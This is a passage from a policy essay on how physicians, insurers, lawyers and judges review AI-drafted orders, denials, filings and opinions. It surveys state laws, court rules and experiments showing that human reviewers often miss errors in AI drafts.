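An order is an instruction to act, such as to give a drug, draw blood or take the patient to a scanner. The hospital rule requires the ordering practitioner, or another practitioner responsible for the patient, to date, time and authenticate each order promptly. It also allows order sets, which are prewritten lists of orders for common situations such as admission for pneumonia. But a hospital can use an order set only if its medical staff and its nursing and pharmacy leaders have approved it and keep reviewing it.

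A committee approves an order set in advance, but it can't do that for an order that AI composes for one patient, because the text is new. The practitioner who signs the order therefore does work that the committee partly did for the order set. A hospital could restore some of that protection by limiting AI to choosing among approved orders and having the practitioner confirm each choice. AI could still choose the wrong order, but it would be less likely to invent a dose.

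If a hospital connects its scribe to its ordering system, an error in a note could also become an order waiting for a signature. In the tests by Fox and colleagues, a clinician offered a patient a choice between two antibiotics, and the note listed both as issued prescriptions. One of the drafts at UC Davis included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan.

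Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI to recommend a diagnosis or course of treatment from a patient's record if they act within the scope of their license and no other law forbids that use. They must review all records created with AI in a manner consistent with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. The statute does not define "reviews." Record standards traditionally describe what a finished record must contain, so they offer little help in deciding whether a physician must replay the recording, compare the draft with earlier notes or only read it through.

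A 2025 Illinois law on AI in therapy covers psychologists, social workers, counselors and other licensed therapists, but not physicians. Therapists may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, and they may not let it generate treatment plans "without review and approval by the licensed professional." A therapist who approves a plan unread breaks this rule, because they have not reviewed it. But a therapist could comply by reading a plausible plan and agreeing with it, without first thinking about what the client needs. The law also doesn't require the therapist to record reasons, so an investigator might have only the approval to go on.

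A memo from the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) describes a Pennsylvania bill that uses essentially the same categories of permitted support as Illinois. The board also circulated Nevada's 2025 law, which has a section on pupils that lists scheduling, managing records and organizing files or notes among the permitted uses. Managing records can involve more than clerical work. A model that condenses a year of counseling notes into a paragraph has to select what matters, and the next counselor may read only that paragraph.

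### Denials of coverage

In utilization review, software can collect the patient's records, find the passages that match each of the insurer's criteria and draft an approval or a denial. The insurer's physician usually can't check the draft against their own memory of the patient, as a physician signing a visit note can.

The Medicare Advantage rule on denials requires a health professional to have "reviewed" the decision. That person needs relevant expertise and a license from any state, but does not always need to share the treating physician's specialty. CMS guidance from 2024 allows plans to use algorithms to assist with these decisions, but plans must base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances, not just on a prediction from other patients' data. Neither the rule nor the guidance requires a clinician to review an approval, which makes sense because a wrong approval does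 not leave the patient without care.

Under California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, AI may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may determine medical necessity, by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. Several states passed similar laws in 2025 with different wording, and some of those took effect in 2026.

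The wording would matter in a case like this. An insurer's software reads the file of a man recovering from a hip operation and drafts a decision refusing him two more weeks in a rehabilitation facility. A physician reads the one-page summary, agrees with it and signs without opening the file.

In California the insurer would struggle to show that the physician considered the man's history, unless the summary happened to contain everything relevant. Arizona's law, which took effect in mid-2026, would be even harder to satisfy. It requires the insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent medical judgment. It also prohibits the director from relying solely on anyone else's recommendation, which is what the physician in this example did.

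Nebraska's law, in force since January 2026, only bars insurers from using AI as the "sole basis" for a denial. An insurer could argue that the physician's agreement was a second basis, even if the physician relied entirely on the software's summary. A Texas law separate from SB 1188 forbids utilization reviewers from using an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly," but allows its use for administrative support. This rule appears to be the strictest, though its boundary is unclear. If a physician reads an AI draft recommending denial and then studies the whole file, the draft may still have influenced the result, and a regulator would have to decide whether the system partly made the denial.

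None of these laws sets a minimum time for review. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests a day, and its software approves 850 and drafts 150 denials. Physicians would need 25 hours to spend ten minutes on each denial, but only two and a half hours to spend one minute on each. Shorter reviews save the insurer money on staff, and the time a physician spent is one of the issues in disputes over denials at Cigna and UnitedHealth. A minimum time would be a crude fix, since confirming that a form is missing takes seconds and reviewing a disputed cancer treatment might take an hour. A more useful rule would require reviewers to record which parts of the file they opened and why the treating physician's reasons did not persuade them.

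These state laws also generally do not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, and federal rules override most state insurance law for Medicare Advantage plans.

A medical board may have no power over a physician, even one who signs every denial. AMA's *Ethical obligations of medical directors* (2022) discusses a court decision about Dr. Morris, an insurer's medical director who handled claims after treatment and made no coverage decisions before it. The court warned against treating much of the insurance business as the practice of medicine, but said that an administrator's actions matter more than the job title. An Arizona court upheld a board's authority over a medical director who had refused to authorize surgery in advance.

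The FSMB's May 2026 report recommends state laws that would close part of this gap. Under these laws, only physicians who are licensed in the patient's state and practice in the same or a similar specialty could decide medical necessity. As Hooper Lundy notes, the federation also accepts that wider reform would need insurance regulators' help.

Physicians' groups want a clinician with real authority involved in every denial. The Washington State Medical Association's *Prohibiting the Use of Artificial Intelligence* supports a ban on AI issuing final denials without a clinician's "meaningful and accountable involvement." Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the AMA adopted policies calling for transparency, audits and physician oversight wherever AI affects care or coverage. JUCM's *AMA Doubles Down on Limits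 For Artificial Intelligence* reports that the AMA also wants reviewers to have appropriate expertise. A treating physician who asks for a call with the reviewer needs to reach someone who understands the case and can change the decision.

Insurers and developers reply that most of the delay and paperwork comes from gathering records, which software can do in seconds. In June 2025 the largest insurers pledged to speed up prior authorization, including by issuing most approvals of complete electronic requests in real time by 2027. NAIRO's *AI Position Paper* points out that they also promised that medical professionals would review all clinical denials. NAIRO supports that requirement, and it represents independent review organizations, whose business depends on clinicians reviewing cases. It adds that a CMS pilot, which began in six states in January 2026, lets AI flag requests but requires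 a qualified clinician to affirm the result.

The two sides largely agree that software may approve care and that a clinician must take responsibility for a denial, but they disagree about how much the clinician must do. An insurer can keep the faster approvals and still have physicians read the full file before a denial, because the time saved on approvals could go to those reviews. If it uses AI to shorten both, patients with unusual cases lose the most, since their reasons for needing care are the least likely to match the standard criteria.

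### Telling patients

The FSMB advises physicians to tell patients when and how they use AI, to get consent before applying a tool to a patient's care, and to explain the tool's limits. Texas requires practitioners to disclose AI they use for diagnostic purposes. That wording may not cover an AI scribe that only writes up the conversation, although its note could shape the next physician's diagnosis. Illinois requires written notice and consent before a therapist uses AI to support therapy in sessions the therapist records or transcribes.

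California took a different approach to messages in a 2024 law, Assembly Bill 3030. Clinics must label AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information unless a licensed provider has "read and reviewed" them. The exemption gives clinics a reason to have someone check each message. But when a clinic says a provider has reviewed a message, it doesn't have to tell the patient that AI generated it, and the patient has no easy way to find out how careful the review was. The Washington State Medical Association's *Ensuring Non-discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* addresses the same trade-off, supporting guidelines that weigh openness against the burden of disclosure when physicians remain the final reviewers.

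Telling patients that an AI scribe will record the visit respects their choice about being recorded and lets them ask to have it turned off if they would rather not discuss an affair or a drug habit while it is on. It does not make the note more accurate. Patients who consent do not know how often the scribe omits an allergy, and their consent does not relieve the physician of responsibility for the note. If every clinic adds a line about AI to its intake forms, few patients will read it.

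A physician can make disclosure more useful by inviting the patient to check the note. Most patients in the United States can now read their notes online, and they know some things better than anyone else, such as which pills they take and whether the physician examined them. A patient who is denied coverage could likewise use disclosure to ask who reviewed the file and what that person thought of the treating physician's reasons. Patients who spoke through an interpreter can catch errors that their physician cannot, but only if the clinic gives them the note in a language they read.

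## What AI may draft for lawyers and judges

A court filing goes straight to an opponent who is looking for mistakes in it, while a visit note may sit unread for months. In the New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025), an advisory committee found that courts rarely forbid lawyers to draft with AI. Most of the disagreement is about what lawyers must certify or disclose when they file.

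### What a lawyer certifies by signing

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a paper to a federal court certifies, to the best of their knowledge and after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances, that it has no improper purpose, such as delay, and that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a nonfrivolous argument for changing it. The lawyer also certifies that its factual claims have evidence behind them, or are marked as likely to have it after more investigation, and that its denials of the other side's factual claims have a basis.

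The rule has set an objective standard since 1983, when the committee that revises it replaced a good-faith test with a stricter one and deleted the requirement that a violation be willful. A lawyer who sincerely believed a chatbot's citation therefore has no defense if a reasonable lawyer would have looked the case up. The committee said a reasonable inquiry depends partly on how much time the lawyer had and whether they had to rely on the client for the facts. Neither factor does much to excuse an unchecked citation, because a lawyer can look up a case in a database in a minute.

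Rule 11 once stated that signing a paper certified that the signer had read it. The committee removed that sentence in 1993 as unnecessary, since the other duties "obviously require" reading the paper. Richmond (2025) observes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that lawyers often sign court papers without considering what the signature means. The deleted sentence would be more useful now that software can produce a brief nobody has read.

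The rule fits AI drafts imperfectly in other ways. Suppose a brief makes a correct point of law but cites an invented case for it. The lawyer could argue that the certification was true because existing law supports the point. A judge would probably answer that nobody who made a reasonable inquiry would cite a case that does not exist, but the rule does not mention citations. An opponent who wants sanctions must serve the motion on the lawyer and allow 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper before filing the motion with the court. This encourages quick corrections but also makes it less risky to file an unchecked draft. The judge can still act without a motion.

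Rule 11 covers only papers submitted to a federal court. A lawyer's professional duties also apply to contracts, letters and advice. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) explains how these duties apply when lawyers use AI. The opinion is advisory, but each state's version of the ABA's model rules binds lawyers in that state.

To be competent under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, but they need not become experts. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. A list of possible deposition questions needs less checking than a brief, because the lawyer will think about each question again before asking it. Lawyers may not rely on the tool alone for work that calls for professional judgment.

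The duty of candor forbids lawyers from knowingly making false statements to a court and requires them to correct any they have made. Under the opinion, lawyers must review AI output for false citations and misleading arguments before filing it. They must also check for omissions, because they have to tell the court about controlling decisions against their client that the other side has not disclosed. A model asked to argue one side may leave out the case most damaging to that side, and checking the draft's citations will not reveal the omission.

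Confidentiality matters earlier, when the lawyer types in the facts. Some tools learn from what users enter and could reveal it to others, including other lawyers at the same firm. The opinion requires lawyers to get the client's informed consent before putting client information into such a tool, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. Leaving out details protects the client but makes the draft more generic, as it does with a child's school records.

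The opinion also covers the duty to supervise and the fees lawyers may charge. A lawyer who bills by the hour can charge for time spent checking an AI draft but not for the hours the tool saved. The lawyer therefore need not lose money by checking carefully, though the client may object to paying for that time.

### Certificates, disclosure and the signature

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered requiring a separate certificate. Chief Judge Elrod recounts in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026) that the proposed rule would have required lawyers and people representing themselves to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its text for accuracy. The court received thirteen comments from judges, professors and practitioners, many of which argued that existing rules already required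 accurate filings. In 2024 the court dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website instead.

The problem has grown since then, as Elrod acknowledges. On February 18, 2026, a database kept by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin listed 239 cases in which lawyers in the United States had filed hallucinated material. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that by early June the database had 1,058 American cases, about 40% of them involving lawyers, which would be roughly 420. This growth does not show that the certificate would have worked, because lawyers' use of AI was growing too, and a lawyer who files a brief unread might sign a certificate unread. Elrod still considers the existing rules "well equipped" for these cases.

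Since June 15, 2026, Florida's amended Rule 2.515 has provided that everyone who signs a court filing, including people without lawyers, represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited." After notice and a chance to be heard, a judge can impose sanctions for violations, ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. Several of the state's judicial circuits had previously ordered filers to disclose AI use and certify accuracy. In *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), the Supreme Court of Florida called those orders reasonable but objected to the patchwork they created. Florida courts may no longer impose their own disclosure or certification requirements for AI, though they can still warn filers about the risks.

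Florida's required representation about legal authorities is stricter than Rule 11. In Florida, signers vouch for a document's "good grounds" only to the best of their knowledge, but their representation about authorities has no such limit. A lawyer who carefully checked forty citations but missed a false one has probably complied with Rule 11, yet has still made an untrue representation in Florida. Judges there may choose not to punish it, since the rule permits sanctions but doesn't require them.

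New York's Part 161, in force since June 1, 2026, is more permissive. Under the New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), state policy is that courts should not prohibit the use of AI to prepare court papers or require lawyers to disclose it when they file. Judges who want their own rule can adopt a model rule under which a signature certifies that the signer has carefully reviewed the paper and that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. A lawyer who files an accurate brief without checking it has therefore made a false certification under the New York model, although in Florida the lawyer's promise about the authorities would be true.

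New York's advisory committee reasoned that a ban would be hard to obey, because software companies now build AI into ordinary programs and lawyers may use it without knowing. It also saw no reason for lawyers to disclose AI use if they have done the required review. The policy applies only when a document is filed, so a judge who later finds a suspicious citation can still ask where it came from.

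Individual New York judges may still write their own AI rules, according to the New York State Bar Association's *The New York State Unified Court System Has Adopted a New Rule* (2026), so the state could end up with the same inconsistency that the committee had complained about among federal judges. A bill described in Fox Rothschild's *AI in New York Litigation* would take the opposite approach from Part 161 by requiring anyone who drafted a civil filing with generative AI to attach an affidavit disclosing that use and certifying that a human verified the content.

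Judges elsewhere continue to regulate AI use one courtroom at a time. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) describes a growing number of standing orders (a judge's general instructions for every case) on whether and how lawyers may use generative AI in filings. In California, Santa Clara County Superior Court's *General Court and Administration Local Rules* require disclosure of AI-generated text, recordings or images in ex parte material, which one side presents to the judge without the other side taking part. A national solution seems distant, since Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported in November 2026 that the federal courts' efforts to write AI rules had stalled over the burden on litigators and even the definition of AI.

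### What mandatory disclosure would add

The facts of *Fletcher* make a fair case for requiring lawyers to disclose AI use. The Fifth Circuit found false quotations in a reply brief and asked the lawyer to explain them. In her first answer, she blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. The judges then searched the case summaries on several free legal websites for the false quotations and found none. If a rule had required her to state on the brief whether she had used AI, she would have had to answer before anyone spent that time, and a lie would have been easy to identify.

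Disclosure could also make a lawyer pause before filing, and the other side could use it to decide which briefs to check first. But this second benefit shrinks as AI use spreads. Suppose 70 of every 100 briefs carried a disclosure, matching the 70% of law firm attorneys who use AI at least weekly. A clerk who checked only those briefs would save less than a third of the work and would miss every false citation from a lawyer who used AI without disclosing it.

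A disclosure rule also has to define AI. UNC Law Library notes that many standing orders confuse AI in general with generative AI. New York's committee proposed a policy on generative AI, but the final version covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. Read literally, that includes a search engine that ranks cases by relevance. The broad definition does little harm in New York's policy, which requires no disclosure, but a disclosure order that used it would apply to nearly every brief.

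Some judges worry about discouraging useful tools. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in San Diego, told the ABA Journal that the early standing orders "smell like fear" and can put people off experimenting. A lawyer who expects a suspicious reading may avoid AI, or may use it and not admit it. More detailed disclosure, such as handing over prompts, could also reveal the lawyer's strategy, whereas stating that AI helped with a brief reveals little. Under the 1983 notes to Rule 11, lawyers need not disclose privileged communications or their own preparatory work, even to defend a filing.

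Florida's approach seems better for most filings, because a judge cares whether the cases are real and accurately described, whoever drafted the brief. Disclosure is easier to justify for the kind of filing Santa Clara singled out, an emergency request decided with only one side present, because no opponent is there to catch a false citation.

### How reliable legal research tools are

The best-known figures on specialized legal tools are now mainly of historical interest because they describe 2024 versions of the products, and the underlying models have improved greatly since. In an article published in 2025, Magesh and colleagues tested AI research products from the two dominant legal publishers and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers, depending on the product. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it.

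Newer testing is more favorable. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI reported that ChatGPT and three smaller legal research products each did somewhat better on legal research questions than lawyers working without AI. The comparison did not include Westlaw and Lexis, the most widely used products, and a lawyer choosing between those two has little public evidence on how often the current versions err.

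Even a low error rate matters in a long brief. If each citation independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, a brief with 20 citations would have an 18% chance of containing at least one error. A firm that filed a brief like that every week would file about nine faulty ones a year, on average.

Legal research products make these errors even though they work from real documents. They search a database for relevant opinions, then give passages to a language model, which writes the answer. The search may return an opinion that a higher court has since reversed. The model may mistake a judge's summary of the losing party's argument for the court's own view. UNC Law Library cites *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 appeals court decision, as an example of problems with such tools.

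This partly explains why the typical false citation has changed. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that first drew wide attention to the problem, the brief cited seven cases that did not exist. Elrod writes that the errors are now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. These are harder to catch. Her court listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations in the *Fletcher* brief. One invented quotation, attributed to the Supreme Court's *Fox v. Vice*, limits defendants to the fees "they would not have incurred but for the frivolous claim." This is so close to the Court's actual words that a lawyer who knew the case would have found nothing odd in it.

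Other statements in the brief were the opposite of the truth. It said that an earlier decision, *Lewis v. Brown & Root*, had overturned a sanctions award, when the court had upheld one. It also said that the other side had never served a formal Rule 11 motion, though they had. Catching that last error required checking the case's own file, because a legal database would not have shown it.

Searching for the citation exposes most invented cases. Finding a false quotation requires opening the opinion and looking for the words, and finding a misstated holding requires reading enough to know what the court decided. Even a citation search can mislead. After the judge in *Mata* attached one of the fake cases to his sanctions opinion, both Westlaw and Lexis briefly carried its full text, with links to the other fake cases it cited. UNC Law Library adds that both services have occasionally linked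 a fake case to a real one with the same volume and page number, so a working link does not prove that the named case exists.

The new rules cover the newer errors unevenly. An invented quotation surely violates Florida's promise that authorities are "accurately cited," but that phrase may not cover a case that the brief quotes correctly but misinterprets. New York's model rule targets fabrication, so a misstated holding would fall mainly under the older ban on frivolous arguments and false statements of fact. The general wording of Rule 11 may cover such misreadings better, since it concerns whether the law supports the argument.

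### What judges may delegate

Judges do not certify their orders the way lawyers certify filings under Rule 11, and nobody can sanction a judge under that rule. An error can also do more damage in an order than in a brief. "When judges do it, it becomes the law," Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, told the ABA Journal.

The classic statement of what a decision maker must do personally comes from *Morgan v. United States* (1936). The Secretary of Agriculture had capped the fees businesses could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The businesses alleged that he had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence and arguments, relying on what the department's staff had told him. The Supreme Court ruled that this, if true, would deny them the full hearing the statute required, because, as Chief Justice Hughes wrote, "the one who decides must hear."

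In *Morgan*, the Court allowed assistants to take, sift and analyze the testimony, as long as the Secretary personally considered the evidence before deciding. The case concerned an agency official, but the principle applies at least as well to judges. If a judge rules on a motion after reading only AI summaries of two long briefs, and one summary leaves out the argument that the court had extended a deadline, the judge has not heard that argument in the sense *Morgan* requires, even if everything in the summaries was accurate.

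The duty is hard to enforce. When the dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, the justices said that the businesses' lawyers should never have been allowed to question the Secretary about how he had reached his decision. A party who suspects that a judge merely approved a machine's draft will usually have only the written opinion as evidence.

On July 31, 2025, the federal judiciary sent interim guidance on AI to all judges and their staff. The judiciary has not published the guidance, but the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) summarized it in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, which had asked about faulty orders by Judges Neals and Wingate. The guidance cautions against delegating "core judicial functions", including deciding cases, to AI and recommends extreme caution with novel legal questions. Judges and their staff should independently verify everything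 AI produces, and they remain accountable for it. They should also consider whether to disclose their use of AI, but the guidance gives the parties no right to know about it.

This advice is temporary and general. The head of the judiciary's AI task force said in September that more guidance might come within a year, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters. Meanwhile, Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) reports that each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy. Practice also differs between chambers. In the survey by Jaitley and colleagues, a third of the federal judges who answered allowed or encouraged their staff to use AI, 20.4% formally prohibited it, and 17.6% discouraged it without banning it.

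"Core judicial functions" clearly include deciding who wins, but the letter's summary leaves unclear whether they include writing the reasons. Local policies have similar gaps. *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026) quotes the District of Columbia courts' rule that users "may not delegate decision-making responsibilities to any AI tool." Yet the same courts' guide for support staff lists predicting case outcomes as a permitted use. Such a prediction is harmless enough when it helps a court plan its workload, but it comes close to a recommendation if the judge sees it before the hearing.

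Judges who draft with AI argue that it leaves them more time to judge. As a federal judge in Texas in July 2026, Albright suggested in *Judges On AI* that AI could organize material for hearings and opinions so that judges can concentrate on contested issues. Much of an opinion recites undisputed facts, such as what each party filed and when. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that federal judges are exploring AI for procedural histories, jury instructions and questions to ask at hearings. Goddard uses it to build timelines and to suggest questions in technical cases. She calls some of the suggestions junk but finds that evaluating them helps her think. Law clerks have written first drafts for generations, and few people think this means that judges no longer decide the cases.

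Schlegel uses AI to search long records and summarize testimony, and he sees no problem with having it proofread a judge's own draft. He objects to letting it decide, because "you want a human being struggling through the difficulties of a case." That struggle often happens during the writing, when a judge who has settled on a result tries to justify it and finds that the reasons do not hold up. A fluent AI draft can hide the weak step in the reasoning. A clerk who got stuck on that step would tell the judge, but a model will usually write a paragraph that glosses over it.

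The reply is strongest against drafts written before the judge decides. Once a judge has read the briefs, reached a result and written down the main reasons, AI can turn those notes into an opinion without taking over the judgment, and the judge can check the draft against the notes. But a judge who reads the briefs after AI has proposed a ruling, to see whether it looks right, is reviewing a machine's decision.

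Texas Bar Practice's *Potential Judicial Uses for AI or Generative AI* (2025) excerpts guidelines from five judges and a computer scientist that allow AI to help draft "routine administrative orders." When both sides have agreed to an extension of time, the judge has almost nothing to decide in granting it. But if one side objects and the judge refuses the extension, an order on the same form can end the case. A court that applies the guideline should therefore ask whether anyone opposes the order as well as whether the form is standard.

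## Why reviewers miss errors in AI drafts

Whoever signs an order, a visit note or an IEP is often the last person who can catch a mistake before the document takes effect. Reviewers make an error of commission when they accept a false statement, and an error of omission when they do not notice that something is missing.

Reviewers can miss both false statements and omissions. A physician might sign a note that says the patient's lungs were clear when nobody listened to them, or that leaves out the fainting spell the patient described. Elena's IEP team might approve a draft that lists her reading score as 19 words out of 30 instead of 11, or that leaves out the audio textbooks the team agreed to. A lawyer might file a brief that includes an invented quotation or fails to mention the controlling decision against the client.

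When a draft omits a fact, reviewers have no sentence to check. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, concludes that they cannot find an omission by reviewing the draft, only by redoing the work. He cites a New York judge who complained that AI-generated filings often ignore controlling decisions of the state's appeals courts.

Williams goes too far, because some reviewers already know what the document should contain. A physician who was in the room may remember the fainting spell, and a lawyer who has practiced in a field for years will notice if the leading case is missing. His point holds fully for reviewers who know the facts only through the draft, such as an insurer's physician who reads a one-page summary.

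### Physicians given faulty drafts

A 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* is the experiment closest to everyday document review. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed and edited AI-drafted replies to 18 messages from fictitious patients. Four drafts contained significant errors. One had a typo in a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth answered a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, with general information about stomach viruses.

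PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 of 20 physicians missed each of the four errors in AI drafts, and that 35% to 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. These figures imply that at least four physicians per faulty draft edited the message but left the error in, so an edited draft has not necessarily been checked. Only one physician corrected all four errors. On average, the physicians missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts, yet 90% of them called the drafts trustworthy afterward.

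Fifteen physicians missed the ketoacidosis, which is only slightly worse than the result for the other errors, so the study provides little evidence that omissions are much harder to catch than false statements. It also had no group of physicians writing replies from scratch, some of whom might have missed the same warning signs.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and they could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the physicians, the comparison group, received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

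Physicians who saw the faulty advice scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who did not. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. Even if the whole drop in accuracy came from the three altered cases, they still got more than half of those right, so they did not simply copy the advice.

The trial compared physicians who received faulty advice with physicians who received correct advice, and it had no group that worked without advice. Part of the gap may therefore exist because correct advice helped physicians with hard cases they would have gotten wrong alone. The trial shows that faulty advice does harm even after training, but it probably overstates how much of that harm comes from automation bias.

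### Experiments with lawyers and judges

Williams writes that existing studies of legal AI measure how often the tools fail but not how often people catch the failures. An experiment from the same month, July 2026, begins to measure the latter. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied debt cases in which the defendant never responds and the court must check the creditor's papers itself. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and had each review 12 real Los Angeles cases against seven legal requirements, with up to ten minutes per case. Half the students also saw an AI's recommendation on each requirement, with the supporting passages quoted from the file.

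On the average requirement, the students with AI were right 5.3 percentage points more often than those working alone, and they were about a quarter faster. They caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students working alone got right. The gains from the AI's correct answers outweighed these losses.

The gains varied with the type of defect. In 18 reviews the creditor had asked for more than its original complaint allowed. Students with AI caught 17 of these, and students without it caught 11. In six reviews the papers failed to prove who had owned the debt at each stage, and both groups caught only three. These numbers are small, and the website counted any requirement a student had not reached after ten minutes as satisfied, which may have reduced the number of defects the slower group caught.

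These students did better than Biro's physicians, probably because they answered a separate question about each requirement, with the evidence beside it. The physicians had to notice a problem in a message that already looked finished.

In a much larger trial, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 sitting judges in Pakistan to receive an AI assistant with training on how to use it, the assistant with only general technology training, or only the general training. Judges who received the targeted training were more likely to adopt the assistant. The tool searched a database of more than 128,000 Pakistani opinions and linked its answers to the sources. But the researchers do not report how often it hallucinated, according to Telkom University's *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), so the trial cannot show how many false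 statements the judges caught.

There is less evidence on teachers. In Coleman and Waterfield's comparison of IEP goals, for example, raters scored finished goals, and the study did not test whether teachers could find errors in a draft. Any estimate of how often an IEP team would miss an invented sensory problem has to rely on results from medicine and law.

### What makes errors easy to miss

In *Bias in the Loop*, the largest experiment on the causes, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a figure, and decided whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the "AI" figures themselves to control the errors.

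The workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that broke one of the task's definitions, although those definitions appeared at the bottom of every screen. By analogy, a lawyer is more likely to notice a wrong date than a real case that does not support the argument, and a teacher is more likely to notice a wrong test score than a goal that measures the wrong skill.

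Beck and colleagues also tested whether effort discourages correction. Half the workers had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures and let more errors through than the other half. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as evidence of automation bias. But these workers also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. For a physician, that gain would not make up for the extra missed errors, because letting a false allergy into the record is usually worse than spending a minute confirming a real one.

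Correcting drafts takes effort in ordinary work too. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 online conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. A physician who has to rewrite most of a drafted reply may save no time, and one in a hurry has a reason to decide the draft is good enough.

Reviewers also edit fluent writing less. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) paid researchers to edit scientific abstracts for a mock conference. When the editors did not know who had written an abstract, they changed AI-written ones less than human-written ones, often because they found the AI text more readable. The study did not test whether they missed errors. Expert reviewers accepted the edited AI and human abstracts at similar rates, so the lighter editing may have been sensible.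 Lighter editing becomes dangerous when a reviewer treats readability as a sign of accuracy, because a model can write false sentences as smoothly as true ones.

Reviewers may also miss errors because errors are rare. Biro and colleagues suggest that their physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. Their experiment could not test this, since every physician saw the same mix of good and bad drafts. In daily practice, physicians would see longer runs of good drafts. Even at the rate that Taylor and colleagues found, a physician would see a dangerously wrong draft only about once a day, and better models will make such drafts rarer.

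Beck and colleagues came closer to testing this by making the first three figures either all correct or all wrong, which had no clear effect on how the workers treated the next seven. Bengio and colleagues, however, cite earlier research in which people's first experiences with a system strongly shaped how they used it later. Seeing three correct figures in a row is also very different from reading good notes for three months, so it remains uncertain how a long run of reliable drafts affects the people who review them.

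Time pressure is a better-supported explanation. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people followed an AI's suggestion more closely when they had less time to decide. Time can be short even without AI. Research attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on each default judgment, checking more than a dozen requirements in a file of about 55 pages. In a sample of 92 requests, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects that should have barred judgment, and the court had granted all six. The students working without AI did better, but they had up to ten minutes and a checklist, so the extra time may explain only part of the difference.

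The time needed to review drafts adds up in medicine as well. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, describes a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that rate, a physician with 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing notes.

A finished draft can also influence how a reviewer looks for evidence. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees, and confirmation bias is the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people without specialist knowledge long AI-written answers and let them research the questions online. Participants became more confident in the answers after the research, even when the answers were wrong. A lawyer who searches only for cases that support a drafted argument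 could likewise become more confident in it even if it is wrong.

In a separate experiment, Recchia and colleagues had some participants read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before talking with the model. These participants did better on questions the model got wrong, but the method gave no advantage overall. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which writing with a chatbot shifted people's opinions toward the ones it suggested. A judge who reads an AI-drafted ruling before the briefs may likewise form a different view of the case than if the judge had read the briefs first.

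### Loss of skill

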